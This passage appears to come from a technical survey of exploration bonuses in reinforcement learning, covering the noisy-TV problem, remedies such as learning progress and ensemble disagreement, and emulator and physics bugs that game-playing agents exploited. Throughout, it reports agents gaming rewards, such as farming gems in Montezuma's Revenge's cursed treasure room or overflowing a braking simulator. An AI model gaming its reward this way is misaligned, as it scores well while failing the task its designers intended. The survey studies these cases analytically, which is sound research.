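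This agent scored 400 points, about a sixth of plain PPO's score and a twentieth of RND's. It behaved similarly in *Private Eye*, where it scored 33, also well below plain PPO, and in *Pitfall!*. But on *Venture*, the same bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712. The randomness in all these games came from the same source, so the damage seems to depend on whether a game has places where a small random slip changes the whole screen.

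The RND agents habitually played with dangerous objects, which the researchers call "dancing with skulls". The habit also appeared in *Pitfall!*, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* it included stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The suggested cause is that such states are rare, not that they are random, although the behavior resembles television-watching. If that is right, the bonus should fall as the agent gets better at surviving, whereas static would keep producing a forward-model bonus however long the agent watched.

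### Four sources of prediction error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a predictor's error may be high:

- **Too little data:** the predictor has trained on few similar examples. An exploration bonus is meant to measure this.
- **Randomness:** the correct answer is partly a matter of chance. This causes the noisy-TV problem.
- **A misspecified model:** the predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the answer.
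- **Learning dynamics:** a good predictor exists, but training fails to find it.

RND avoids prediction error from randomness, because its target is fixed, and from misspecification, because the designer can choose a predictor able to represent the target exactly. Training failures can still keep the error high. In the two-room case, the RND predictor only has to recognise which room the agent is in, and it soon learns to do so.

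Static on a screen is harder for RND because every picture is a new input. The target network's output for each picture is fixed, but the predictor has never trained on that exact picture. The prediction error therefore looks like the error from too little data, and the bonus may fall only slowly.

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested RND in such a setting. Their agent moved through a four-room maze, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one of the other rooms, they added a coordinate that took a random value at every step. They compared PPO plus RND with single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), which has no novelty bonus. An SGCRL agent heads for states that its network represents as similar to the goal, and training lowers that similarity along routes that fail.

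Without noise, SGCRL reached the goal in 98 per cent of attempts and RND in 90 per cent. Adding the noisy room reduced success by about 8 per cent for SGCRL and 11 per cent for RND. They differed much more in how they used their time, with RND spending two to four times as long as SGCRL in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. RND also covered 91 per cent of the possible states, against 36 per cent for SGCRL. However, the random coordinate creates new states even when the agent stands still, so high coverage here is not a sign of success.

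RND can also waste effort on novelty that involves no randomness. In a second experiment, the agent could move freely along an extra dimension that was irrelevant to the goal. RND covered 65 per cent of the enlarged space, compared with 40 per cent for SGCRL. Having many irrelevant states to visit can therefore distract an agent much as static does, and a language model can produce a similarly large number of them by writing meaningless text.

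### Learning progress, disagreement and noise estimates

One remedy is to reward improvement in the predictor instead of its error. The predictor doesn't improve on static, so an agent watching it gets no bonus. Burda and colleagues trace both kinds of reward to two 1991 papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber. They chose RND partly because measuring improvement tended to take a lot of computation.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* offers a cheaper version, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses a forward model and a second network, the error model, which estimates how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

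$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}] - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

where ε is the logarithm of the mean squared prediction error. Suppose an update cuts the error in a new corridor from 0.5 to 0.05. The bonus there is log 10, or about 2.3. If the error on static is 0.5 both before and after the update, the bonus is zero.

The paper proves that comparing the current forward model directly with a single earlier copy, though simpler, can give a negative bonus even when the new data were informative. If the bonus uses the expected error instead, it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, under some assumptions about the noise.

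Another remedy is ensemble disagreement. The system trains several forward models on the same experience and uses the variance of their predictions as the bonus. In an unfamiliar place, the predictions differ because the models have had too little data. When the agent watches static, the models should all come to predict the same average picture, so the bonus fades even though every prediction is wrong. This method requires training several models, and the agent can still waste time on the static before their predictions converge.

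A third approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent (AMA), from 2022, predicts both the next state and how far off that prediction is likely to be because of randomness. Its bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of this estimate. If the estimate is accurate and the multiple is right, the bonus for watching static averages zero. Static can still attract the agent until it has enough data for an accurate estimate.

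*Beyond Noisy-TVs* shows this delay in a test on pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus fell to zero in both cases after about 150 training steps. AMA's bonus took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it was higher for the random digits than for the repeated 0.

The same paper compared the methods on Mountain Car, a simple driving task. The researchers gave the agent an extra action that froze the car and replaced its true position and speed with random numbers. They divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

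| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise estimation (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Curiosity with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

LPM lost the least, but its lead over the ensemble under noise was smaller than the variation between its runs. Without noise, the ensemble explored considerably more than LPM. AMA was designed for noisy environments but did badly in them. It was also the weakest method without noise, so noise explains only part of its poor performance.

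The bottom row also shows that filtering can fail. Inverse-dynamics features come from training a network to work out which action led from one screen to the next. This training does little to preserve information about things the agent cannot affect, so the features should leave out a television in the background. But when the agent's own action triggers the noise, the network can use the noise to identify the action, and the features may preserve it. The television with a channel button also slowed down agents that used these features.

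*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) filters the noise differently. Its network learns to recognise which later states belong to the same run as a given state and action. Fresh static does not help with this task, so training does not push the network to represent it. The agent earns a bonus where its future is hard to predict from the network's representation. In one test, the agent covered every state of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. The test compared the agent only with the maximum possible coverage, so it does not show whether another method would have had difficulty there.

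A different kind of remedy limits the harm a bonus can do to the final policy. Designers often just reduce the bonus's weight until the bad behaviour disappears. Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias (2024) note in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that this can make the bonus less useful and does not generally guarantee that the best policies stay the best. They instead convert the bonus into potential-based form to guard against the "hacking of intrinsic rewards".

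In this form the agent earns the change in some quantity, called the potential, and not the quantity itself:

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(\text{new}) - \phi(\text{old})$$

Here φ is the potential, not the screen features above, and γ is the discount factor. The potential might be the number of different states visited so far. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) prove in *BAMDP Shaping* that if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, no algorithm can settle on a policy that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real one. Such a potential must eventually level off, after which every action earns the same bonus. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so an agent could still spend a long time watching static before the potential levels off.

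### Whether watching the television is reward gaming

The noisy-TV problem is clearly a case of reward hacking on a broad definition. *AI Finds A Way* describes reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, which includes collecting a novelty bonus from static. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, which exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes it. Changing the channel is reward gaming because it doesn't alter the forward model or the bonus formula.

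Stricter definitions also require harm to the real objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true one. Lidayan and colleagues reserve the term for agents that converge on behaviour that maximises the combined reward to the detriment of the real reward. The maze agents that eventually learned to reach the goal don't meet that standard, because they were only delayed. The agent that kept crossing between two rooms is a better candidate, because it had converged and scored far less than an agent with no bonus.

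Even there, no one has shown that crossing back and forth maximised the combined reward. Whether watching noise is the best policy depends on the size of the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, a television that gives a bonus of 0.01 per step forever is worth 1 point in total, while a 1-point goal 100 steps away is worth about 0.37. The agent therefore does better by watching if the route to the goal gives little bonus and reaching the goal ends the episode. If the television gives only 0.001 per step, watching it is worth 0.1, and an agent that still watches has failed to learn the better policy.

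A recent experiment shows that agents can fail in this second way. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents artificial needs that grew over time and rewarded them for relieving those needs, for example by picking up a key. In some runs the agents also had a button that reset all the needs at once. Agents solved a task that involved unlocking a door and reaching a goal in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it.

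The reward for relieving needs could total at most 0.75 per episode. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a way to solve the task that earned more than this, so the best policy still solved it. The trained agents didn't follow a polished strategy for collecting the reward either, since their actions stayed close to random. Subtracting 0.1 points for each press restored success in every run.

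Metoyer compares the button to the noisy TV, since both let an agent produce its own intrinsic reward without helping the task. Unlike the TV, the button tampers with the values that the reward function reads, and its reward is capped. The result is still relevant to the TV because it shows that an agent can get stuck near an easy source of reward even when that source isn't worth staying for. The two-room agent may therefore have been gaming its reward in the strict sense, or it may have failed to learn.

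In either case, the television is not a reward flaw in the sense used so far, because the agent gets no extrinsic reward for watching it. This makes the problem easier for a designer to notice, since an agent stuck at a television gets a low score, while one that exploits a flaw in the game's score gets a high score and can look successful.

### Whether the trap could shield the extrinsic reward

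A noisy TV might protect against flaws in the extrinsic reward, because an agent that spends its time watching static is less likely to explore the states where it would find them. This is an inference, since none of the experiments above contained a reward flaw for the agent to find.

The Mountain Car results give it some support. If a flaw lay in one of the 100 bins, chosen at random, the agent with inverse-dynamics features would have had about a 91 per cent chance of visiting that bin without noise and 13 per cent with noise. For LPM, the chance would have fallen only from 77 to 67 per cent. A legitimate reward in the same bin would have been equally hard to find, so this protection has the same drawback as any narrow search.

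The protection also looks unreliable. Some agents in the television maze eventually learned to reach the distant goal, and RND's success in the four-room maze fell by only about 11 per cent. Agents would have had little protection from a reward flaw at either goal. One visit can be enough for an agent to start learning from the ordinary reward, and a room that gives 1,000 points per step would then easily outweigh a television that gives 1.

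If the television stood in the passage to the faulty side room, the agent would spend more time near the flaw than it would without the noise, and a few random steps could take it inside. Designers also have good reason to remove the trap, because it keeps the agent from learning the task. If they replace the bonus with one that ignores noise, the agent resumes exploring the rest of the environment, including any flaws there.

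## Emulator and physics bugs that exploring agents have found

Exploring agents have found accidental faults in real games and simulators. Not all of these faults earned points, and training did not always reinforce the behaviour that exploited them. The published cases also differ in the kind of search used, and several of the best-known ones involved no novelty bonus.

### The treasure room curse

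The clearest case comes from Go-Explore, the archive-based search, playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. Each level ends in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. After a while the character normally falls through the floor into the next level. According to Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge*, a page of tricks found by human players, a player can stay by pushing against the right-hand side from entry until the music stops. The player can then collect enough gems to roll the score over at 1 million but can never leave the room, so players call it a curse.

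Go-Explore rediscovered the trick through random actions. Ecoffet and colleagues report that in 51 of the 57 runs that solved level 1, the highest-scoring route in the archive used the bug. This kind of search may be well suited to finding the trick, which consists mostly of holding the joystick in one direction. The program usually repeats its previous action, so it holds a direction for about 20 steps on average, or a little over a second of play.

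Reaching the room was the harder part. Before Go-Explore, standard agents without a novelty bonus had not solved level 1 in as many as 22 billion frames, and random network distillation (RND) had solved it in 10 per cent of runs.

Once a single bout of exploration had triggered the bug, the program tended to preserve it, because the archive keeps the highest-scoring route to each cell. A trapped character looks much like one that is passing through, so the program will often assign both to the same cell. The trapped character has collected more gems, so the program keeps its route. The next bout from that cell starts with the bug already active and collects more gems, so the program replaces the saved route with one in which the character stays trapped for longer.

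Replacing a route also makes the program more likely to pick that cell again. In these runs, the probability of choosing a cell was proportional to

$$W = 1 + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{c + 0.001}} + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{v + 0.001}}$$

where c is the number of times the program has chosen the cell and v is the number of times it has visited it. A better route resets c to zero and leaves v alone. For a cell that the program has chosen 100 times and visited 10,000 times, W jumps from about 1.01 to 4.17, so the cell becomes roughly four times as likely to be the next choice. The reset has a sensible purpose, because a better way of reaching a cell may open up new territory. In the cursed treasure room, each extra gem can trigger it.

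If Go-Explore's second phase had trained a policy on a recording with a long stay in the cursed room, the policy would probably have had to learn to exploit the bug to match the score. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore first discarded every route that ended on a lower level than the highest in the archive. This works because the agent cannot leave the room after triggering the bug, so a route that reached level 2 cannot have triggered it on level 1.

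The filter relies on someone knowing about the bug and how it blocks progress. It would miss a bug that gave reward and then let the character move on.

The version of Go-Explore whose cells recorded the character's position and level needed no filter. It cut a cell's weight by a factor of ten for each level it lay behind the furthest level reached. Once a run had reached level 3, the treasure room on level 1 had a hundredth of its usual weight. These runs spent less time on the bug, and none of their highest-scoring routes used it. Changing where the search spent its time was enough to keep the exploit out of those routes, even though the bug was still in the game and higher scores still took priority in the archive.

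### A newer bug in the same game

Mhammedi and Cohan found an undocumented bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The middle room of each level contains a torch and a rolling skull. If the character jumps left from a rope while carrying a key and hits the platform where the skull rolls, the game takes the key and awards points.

Each key earns these points only once. However, the key in the level's first room reappears after a delay. This feature is harmless on its own, but combined with the minor bug, it lets the agent fetch the key and repeat the jump for unlimited points.

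The search that found this bug runs its copies of the game in four groups and ranks the copies by score, using novelty only to break ties. When one copy earns points from the bug, its group soon restarts from that copy's position, and so does any other group whose best score is lower. The whole search can therefore end up in the same loop and stop exploring the rest of the game.

The researchers blocked the loop with a small detector. Each time a copy earned points, the program compared a patch of the screen with reference pictures of the middle room and checked the last four frames for sudden movement near the rope. If both tests were positive, the program treated that copy as dead and restarted it from the position of a better one, so the exploit never reached the imitation training.

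They handled the treasure room curse differently. Their evaluation program discards any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, so the exploit doesn't affect the reported scores or which version of the policy they keep. A policy can still use the exploit during training.

When Mhammedi and Cohan picked winners at random from the surviving copies, the search failed to complete the first level. The search as a whole therefore depended on the novelty signal, but it is unclear how much novelty contributed to finding the rope bug.

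### A key that comes back

The history of the reappearing key includes *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). Salimans and Chen used the backward algorithm, which Go-Explore later borrowed, to train an agent from one recording of human play. They made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes.

The agent beat the human demonstration's 71,500 points, partly by picking up more diamonds. It also collected a key that had reappeared, which let it continue differently from the demonstration. Salimans and Chen had not known that the key could reappear. The agent had no novelty bonus and found the key by varying the demonstrated route.

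Some of the highest-scoring policies that Mhammedi and Cohan trained go back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key returns, which can be quicker than fetching keys from distant rooms. This helps explain why their best run averaged 263,111 points, compared with 196,312 across all runs. No one tried to remove this behaviour, and Mhammedi and Cohan regard it as legitimate because some levels require the first room's key more than once. Whether it counts as a reward flaw depends on what the designer wanted, which can't be determined from the game's code.

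### Two curious Pong players

In most Atari games, a curious agent plays against a fixed program. Burda and colleagues wanted to know how much that opponent contributed to what their agents learned, so they had one network control both paddles in Pong, with the error of its forward model as its only reward. The score was meaningless with the same agent on both sides, so they tracked how long each game lasted.

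The rallies grew longer until they reached a limit of the emulator. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began to cycle through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The policy then collapsed.

This was an environment bug but not a reward flaw, since there was no extrinsic reward to collect. The novelty bonus had reinforced the long rallies that led to the breakdown, but it is harder to tell whether it also reinforced the broken state. The bonus may well have risen there, because randomly changing colours resemble a noisy TV. However, an agent cannot learn which actions are better when none of them has any effect, and Burda and colleagues describe a crash rather than a policy that kept returning to the colours.

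Some bugs reduce an agent's reward. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software that most researchers use to run Atari games, had a bug that stopped the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from exceeding 1 million. In their 2020 follow-up, Ecoffet and colleagues had to patch it before they could compare their agents with the human record of 1.2 million. The final policies averaged more than 1.7 million. An agent has no incentive to seek out such a bug, and only a very good player runs into it. In the variant that trains a policy during the search, they also ended each episode when the character died, to avoid another bug in the software.

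### Bugs found without a novelty bonus

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found a bug that gives a very large number of points in Q*bert, a game about jumping between platforms. They used an evolution strategy, which in each round made 798 copies of a network with 1.7 million weights, added small random changes to each copy's weights and let each copy play a game. It then updated the network with an average of the changes from the 50 best copies, counting those with higher scores more. It kept no record of which states the copies had visited.

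In one of three training runs, the agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the next round. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to almost 1 million before time ran out.

The exploit was unreliable. The researchers tested the final network in 30 games with slightly different starts, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The average was 263,242, which is about what eight games near 1 million would produce. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

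Training clearly reinforced the exploit to some extent, because the program selected only for game score and the final network could still trigger the bug. But unlike ordinary policy gradients, the method uses only the ranking of the scores, so the best copy gets about 8 per cent of the weight whether it wins by ten points or by 900,000. One lucky copy can therefore change the network only slightly. Copies that triggered the bug probably had to rank near the top in several rounds before the network learned the exploit.

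The same method found an exploit in Q*bert that did not rely on a bug. When an enemy was next to it, the agent jumped off the platforms and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but gained enough points for killing the enemy to earn the life back, and it repeated this over and over.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, a well-known source of physics exploits. Two teams trained against each other with PPO. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and seekers for spotting them. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not on the floor, so seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to force ramps out of the play area by exploiting the contact physics.

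These tricks helped a team win, so training reinforced them. The main experiment had no novelty bonus. The agents reached new situations because their opponents kept improving, and a tactic that had worked for millions of games could suddenly stop working.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects similar stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In one, a program searching for a gentle way to brake landing aircraft exploited a simulator bug. It found forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded them as almost zero, which earned a perfect score. In another, the physics worked properly but the reward was flawed, and virtual creatures that were supposed to evolve ways of moving grew tall and fell over instead. In both cases, selection for a high score was enough to find the exploit.

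### Whether broken states attract a novelty bonus

There are good reasons to expect novelty bonuses to draw agents toward bugs. A bug can produce screens that nothing else in the game produces, such as Pong's cycling colours or Q*bert's blinking platforms, and RND's prediction error on those screens should be large. A bug can also break a rule that a forward model has learned. If a character has always stopped at walls, the model's prediction will be wrong the first time the character walks through one. A bug that lets the character into a sealed-off part of the map also gives the agent access to many unvisited states, each with its own bonus.

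The two bugs in *Montezuma's Revenge* that give points do not fit this pattern well, because they look almost normal. In the treasure room, the character's continued presence is unusual, but the room and the gems look the same as on an ordinary visit, so a bonus that depends on the current screen would barely change. The rope bug is also hard to detect. A jump from that rope is not suspicious in itself, so Mhammedi and Cohan ran their detector only when the agent had just earned points. A novelty bonus computed from the screen would also have trouble distinguishing an ordinary jump from one that triggers the bug.

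The novelty bonus fades as a state becomes familiar, so it can better explain why an agent reaches a broken state than why it stays there. In both *Montezuma's Revenge* cases, the search kept the exploit because of its score. Random colours might hold an agent for longer if its bonus comes from a forward model, but that is the noisy-TV problem, which does not require a broken emulator.

Agents also receive the novelty bonus for reaching ordinary new states, which usually far outnumber broken ones. An exploring agent may therefore spend nearly all its time in working parts of the game, even if a typical broken state gives a larger bonus than a typical new room.

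Testing this would require comparing the bonus in broken states with the bonus in working states that the agent has visited equally rarely. None of the studies above made that comparison. Visually strange faults probably attract a novelty bonus and subtle ones probably do not, but this is a guess from a handful of cases.

### Why the anecdotes give no rate

It is tempting to count the cases and see which kind of search finds more bugs:

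| Case | What found it | Did novelty guide the search? | Did it earn task reward? | Did the final agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure room curse | Go-Explore | Yes, partly | Yes | No, researchers removed the routes |
| Rope bug | Parallel search with RND | Yes, to break ties | Yes | No, researchers blocked it |
| Pong breakdown | PPO with curiosity | Yes, entirely | No | The policy collapsed |
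| Reappearing key | Training from a demonstration | No | Yes, by opening doors | Yes |
| Q*bert bug | Evolution strategy | No | Yes | Yes, in some games |
| Hide-and-seek physics | PPO with competing teams | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft overflow | Evolutionary algorithm | No | Yes | Yes |

In this small collection, no final agent used a score-raising bug that a novelty-guided search had found. This was due to the researchers' actions rather than any safety property of novelty. Both Go-Explore and the newer parallel search separate exploring from training, which gave people a chance to step in between the two. An agent that trains on the score and a novelty bonus at the same time has no such gap between exploring and training.

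The table cannot show which method finds more bugs either, because researchers rarely know how many bugs a game contains. *Montezuma's Revenge* had been the standard exploration benchmark for about a decade when the rope bug turned up, and the game may contain others. The amount of searching also varied greatly. Go-Explore's 100 runs lasted 1.2 billion frames each, while the Q*bert result came from three runs with a limit on computing time.

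The figure of 51 out of 57 covers one bug in one game, among runs that had already solved the level, and is not a general rate. It counts only the highest-scoring route in each archive, so the other six runs may also have triggered the bug.

Selection bias makes the problem worse. Researchers look closely at scores that seem too good, so they are more likely to notice bugs that raise the score. A character could walk through a wall thousands of times without affecting any metric that researchers plot. The Pong breakdown earned no points, but it caused a visible jump in game length. Researchers also have more reason to write about an amusing exploit than about a long search that found nothing odd.

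None of the studies above made a fair comparison, which would run the same agent on the same game for the same number of frames, with and without a novelty bonus. Such a comparison would count how many of a known set of faults each version reached and, separately, how many it learned to exploit.

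## Reaching a hidden flaw by chance and by directed search

An agent cannot learn to exploit a reward flaw that it never reaches, so the protection from a narrow search comes down to a probability. Suppose each episode reaches the flaw with a small probability p. If the policy does not change in the meantime, the probability that at least one of E episodes reaches the flaw is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^E \approx 1-e^{-pE}$$

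The protection is strong while E is much smaller than 1/p, but almost gone once E is several times 1/p. A flaw that is harmless in a short training run can therefore become a problem in a longer one.

### A flaw behind 30 choices

Suppose an agent must make 30 correct choices in a row, each between two options, to reach the maze's faulty side room. A wrong choice ends the episode, and the agent earns no reward before it reaches the room. An agent that chooses at random gets there with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about once in 1.07 billion episodes. Its chance of reaching the room at least once is about 0.09 per cent in a million episodes, 61 per cent in a billion, and 99.99 per cent in ten billion.

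Each extra choice halves p, so training for a thousand times as long lets a random agent reach flaws only about ten choices deeper. The chance of finding a flaw also rises with the number of flaws. If the maze had 1,000 such rooms, each behind its own sequence of 30 choices, a random agent would have about a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one of them over a million episodes. Designers usually don't know how many flaws there are, so they can't work out this probability for a real task.

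A directed explorer does much better because it keeps its progress. Suppose it always returns safely to the furthest point it has reached, makes one random guess there and then starts a new episode. Each guess is right half the time, so each choice takes two episodes on average and the whole route takes 60. If it instead keeps guessing until it gets one wrong, it needs about 31 episodes, or about 16 if it also remembers which options were wrong.

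Returning safely is a strong assumption. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of error at each step, it completes a 30-step return only about 21 per cent of the time. Go-Explore was built to avoid this problem, called derailment. With these errors, the explorer needs about 139 episodes instead of 60. That is still very few, but errors make the number of episodes grow exponentially with distance. At the same error rate, a flaw behind 300 choices would take about 180 million episodes to reach.

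| How the agent explores | Average episodes to reach the room |
|---|---|
| Random choices throughout | 1.07 billion |
| Safe return, one new guess per episode | 60 |
| The same, with a 5% chance of error per step on the way back | 139 |
| Safe return, guessing on until it is wrong | 31 |
| The same, remembering wrong options | 16 |
| Learned route through 25 choices, then random choices | 32 |

### Distance from the learned path

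The last row of the table assumes that the ordinary reward has already taught the agent the first 25 choices. The agent then has to make only five more by chance, which happens on average once in 32 episodes. The difficulty of finding the flaw therefore depends on its distance from the path the agent has learned. This distance can shrink as the agent gets better at its task, even if its exploration method stays the same. The Q\*bert bug fits this pattern, since an undirected agent found it after completing the first level.

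The figure of 32 also depends on the agent having no preference at the last five choices. If it has instead learned to turn away from the room at each of them, and explores by epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1, it turns toward the room only 5 per cent of the time at each choice, and does so at all five about once in 3.2 million episodes. A learned preference can therefore keep an agent from reaching a flaw that is only a few steps away, for as long as the preference lasts.

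The consequence of a wrong choice also matters. The 30-choice route is hard to find by chance because one wrong choice ends the episode. If a wrong choice instead moved the agent back one step, random choices would take it to the end of a 30-square corridor in roughly 900 steps on average, so length alone gives little protection.

### One visit may not be enough

An agent usually has to reach a flaw more than once to learn to exploit it. Suppose a single visit to the room leads to an update that raises the probability of each of the 30 correct choices from 0.50 to 0.55. Another visit is then about 17 times as likely, but it would still happen only once in about 62 million episodes, and other updates could undo the change before then. After a few visits fairly close together, the probability of reaching the room would rise fast.

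Reaching the flawed state reinforces the exploit only if the agent also receives the reward there. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies tasks where the agent sometimes doesn't, for instance because a sensor or a human expert has to supply the reward.

### DeepSea, a model of the problem

The 30-choice route closely resembles a standard problem in the theory of exploration, now usually called DeepSea. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the agent starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid. At each step it sinks one row and moves either left or right. The action that moves it right varies from cell to cell, so the agent has to learn the correct one for each cell. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, which adds 1 point, or a bomb, which subtracts 1 point. The agent can open the chest only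 by moving right at every step, and each move right subtracts 0.01/N points.

An agent that acts at random opens the chest with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode. For N = 50, it needs about 1.1 quadrillion episodes on average (the paper's figure of "over a quintillion" is too high). Adding random actions to a learned policy doesn't help, because the agent learns to go left to avoid the small penalty for moving right.

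An optimistic agent, which assumes that the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise, reaches the chest within N episodes. It goes right wherever it knows how, and each episode teaches it the correct action in at least one more cell. The agent cannot tell a reward flaw from treasure, since both give reward, so optimism leads it to either equally well.

Some directed methods fail at DeepSea too. Osband and colleagues describe a "myopic" explorer that takes an action only for its expected reward or for what it will learn at the next step. Once this agent knows what the actions do in the first cell, going right there brings a small penalty and teaches it nothing new, so it stops going right. Opening the chest requires what they call deep exploration, in which the agent also considers what an action will let it learn later. A novelty bonus can provide this, because the return includes bonuses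 from later steps.

Experiments agree with the theory. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) tested two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, and Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for efficient exploration. They ran each algorithm for 10,000 episodes on each grid size, from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50, and only Bootstrapped DQN coped well as the grids grew. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a plain actor-critic agent could not get beyond a depth of about 14 in 100,000 episodes. The paper's directed method reached the goal at a depth of 250 in 99 of 100 runs of a million episodes, and its learning time grew only with the square of the depth.

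### When random exploration is enough

DeepSea is close to a worst case for random exploration, which often works much better on real tasks. Small design choices can also make an agent explore systematically without an explicit bonus. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) studied agents that search for a goal with no initial knowledge. Earlier work had concluded that the search time could grow exponentially unless the designer augmented the learning method. They proved that penalizing each action or changing the agent's initial value estimates is enough to prevent this exponential growth.

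A penalty for each action makes an agent search more widely because its estimate for an action falls each time it tries that action without success. Untried actions keep their initial estimates and soon look better. A designer who adds a time penalty only to make an agent hurry may therefore also make it explore more. The effect is probably less reliable in neural networks, where an update for one action can also lower the estimates for actions the agent has never tried.

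Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked why deep reinforcement learning so often succeeds with random exploration. They listed every state of 155 environments taken from Atari games, Procgen levels and MiniGrid gridworlds, some shortened to keep the number of states manageable. In 104 of these environments, an agent can play perfectly by working out the average return of each available action if every later action were random, and then taking the action with the highest average. PPO found the best policy in 80 of those 104 environments and in 15 of the other 51.

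They built a measure of difficulty on this finding, the effective horizon H. It comes from an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, completes each sequence m times with random actions, and compares the average returns. The algorithm commits to the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next step. The number of steps it needs is

$$N = T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^H, \qquad H = k+\log_A m$$

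where T is the length of an episode and A is the number of actions. The values of k and m are those that give the lowest H while still finding the best policy at least half the time.

If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, H is about as large as T, and a 30-step task with two actions would need around a trillion steps. If every correct action earns a reward, H is small and barely depends on T. At H = 5, the same task would need only 28,800 steps. For the first 50 steps of *Freeway*, H is at most 10.2, and both PPO and DQN solved the task within 1.5 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ steps under the worst-case formula.

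The best policy in this theory is the one with the highest reward, so if a flaw yields more reward than the intended task, the best policy is to exploit it. If smaller rewards lead to the flaw, the effective horizon is low and a randomly exploring agent is likely to learn the exploit. The lagoon in CoastRunners is probably an example. If the agent gets no reward on the way, as in the 30-choice maze, the effective horizon is nearly as long as the route.

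An older measure, the covering length, is the number of episodes a randomly acting agent needs for an even chance of trying every action in every state. It predicted how long PPO took to learn much less well than the effective horizon did, with a rank correlation of 0.35 against 0.81. An agent often doesn't need to see everything to learn a task. In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the episode, but an agent can find the best policy after visiting very few of them. In a task like this, undirected exploration can protect against reward flaws, because training succeeds without visiting most of the states where they might be.

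The main result also holds when the environment is partly random. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) modified the same 155 environments so that each step had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, the simple rule still earned at least 95 per cent of the best possible return. They also built a learning algorithm that explores only at random. It found the best policy in 85 per cent of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed.

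### Agents without bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a real game, chance was not enough to get standard agents through level 1. Ecoffet and colleagues collected published results for standard agents without a novelty bonus, including DQN, A3C, Ape-X and IMPALA. None completed the level, and all scored 2,500 points or less, even after as many as 22 billion frames, which is more than 11 years of continuous play at normal speed. The survey excluded agents that learned from human demonstrations or were tested in a version of the game without randomness.

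The treasure room is at the end of level 1, so none of these agents could have learned to exploit its bug. Not reaching the room fully prevented the exploit, but it also kept the agents from the rest of the game. Agents trained with a novelty bonus, random network distillation (RND), did complete the level, but rarely. Go-Explore, which could reload saved states, completed it far more often, so the ability to return to a state may matter as much as a preference for new ones for reaching such a flaw.

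In *Pitfall!*, the standard agents never scored above zero. Many actions lose a few points and the first reward is far away, so the agents learned to stand still or walk back and forth near the start. DeepSea poses the same problem by giving a small penalty for moving toward the chest. Training on the ordinary reward made the agents less likely to reach a distant reward than they were before training, and it would also make them less likely to reach a distant flaw.

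### Benchmarks where bonuses added little

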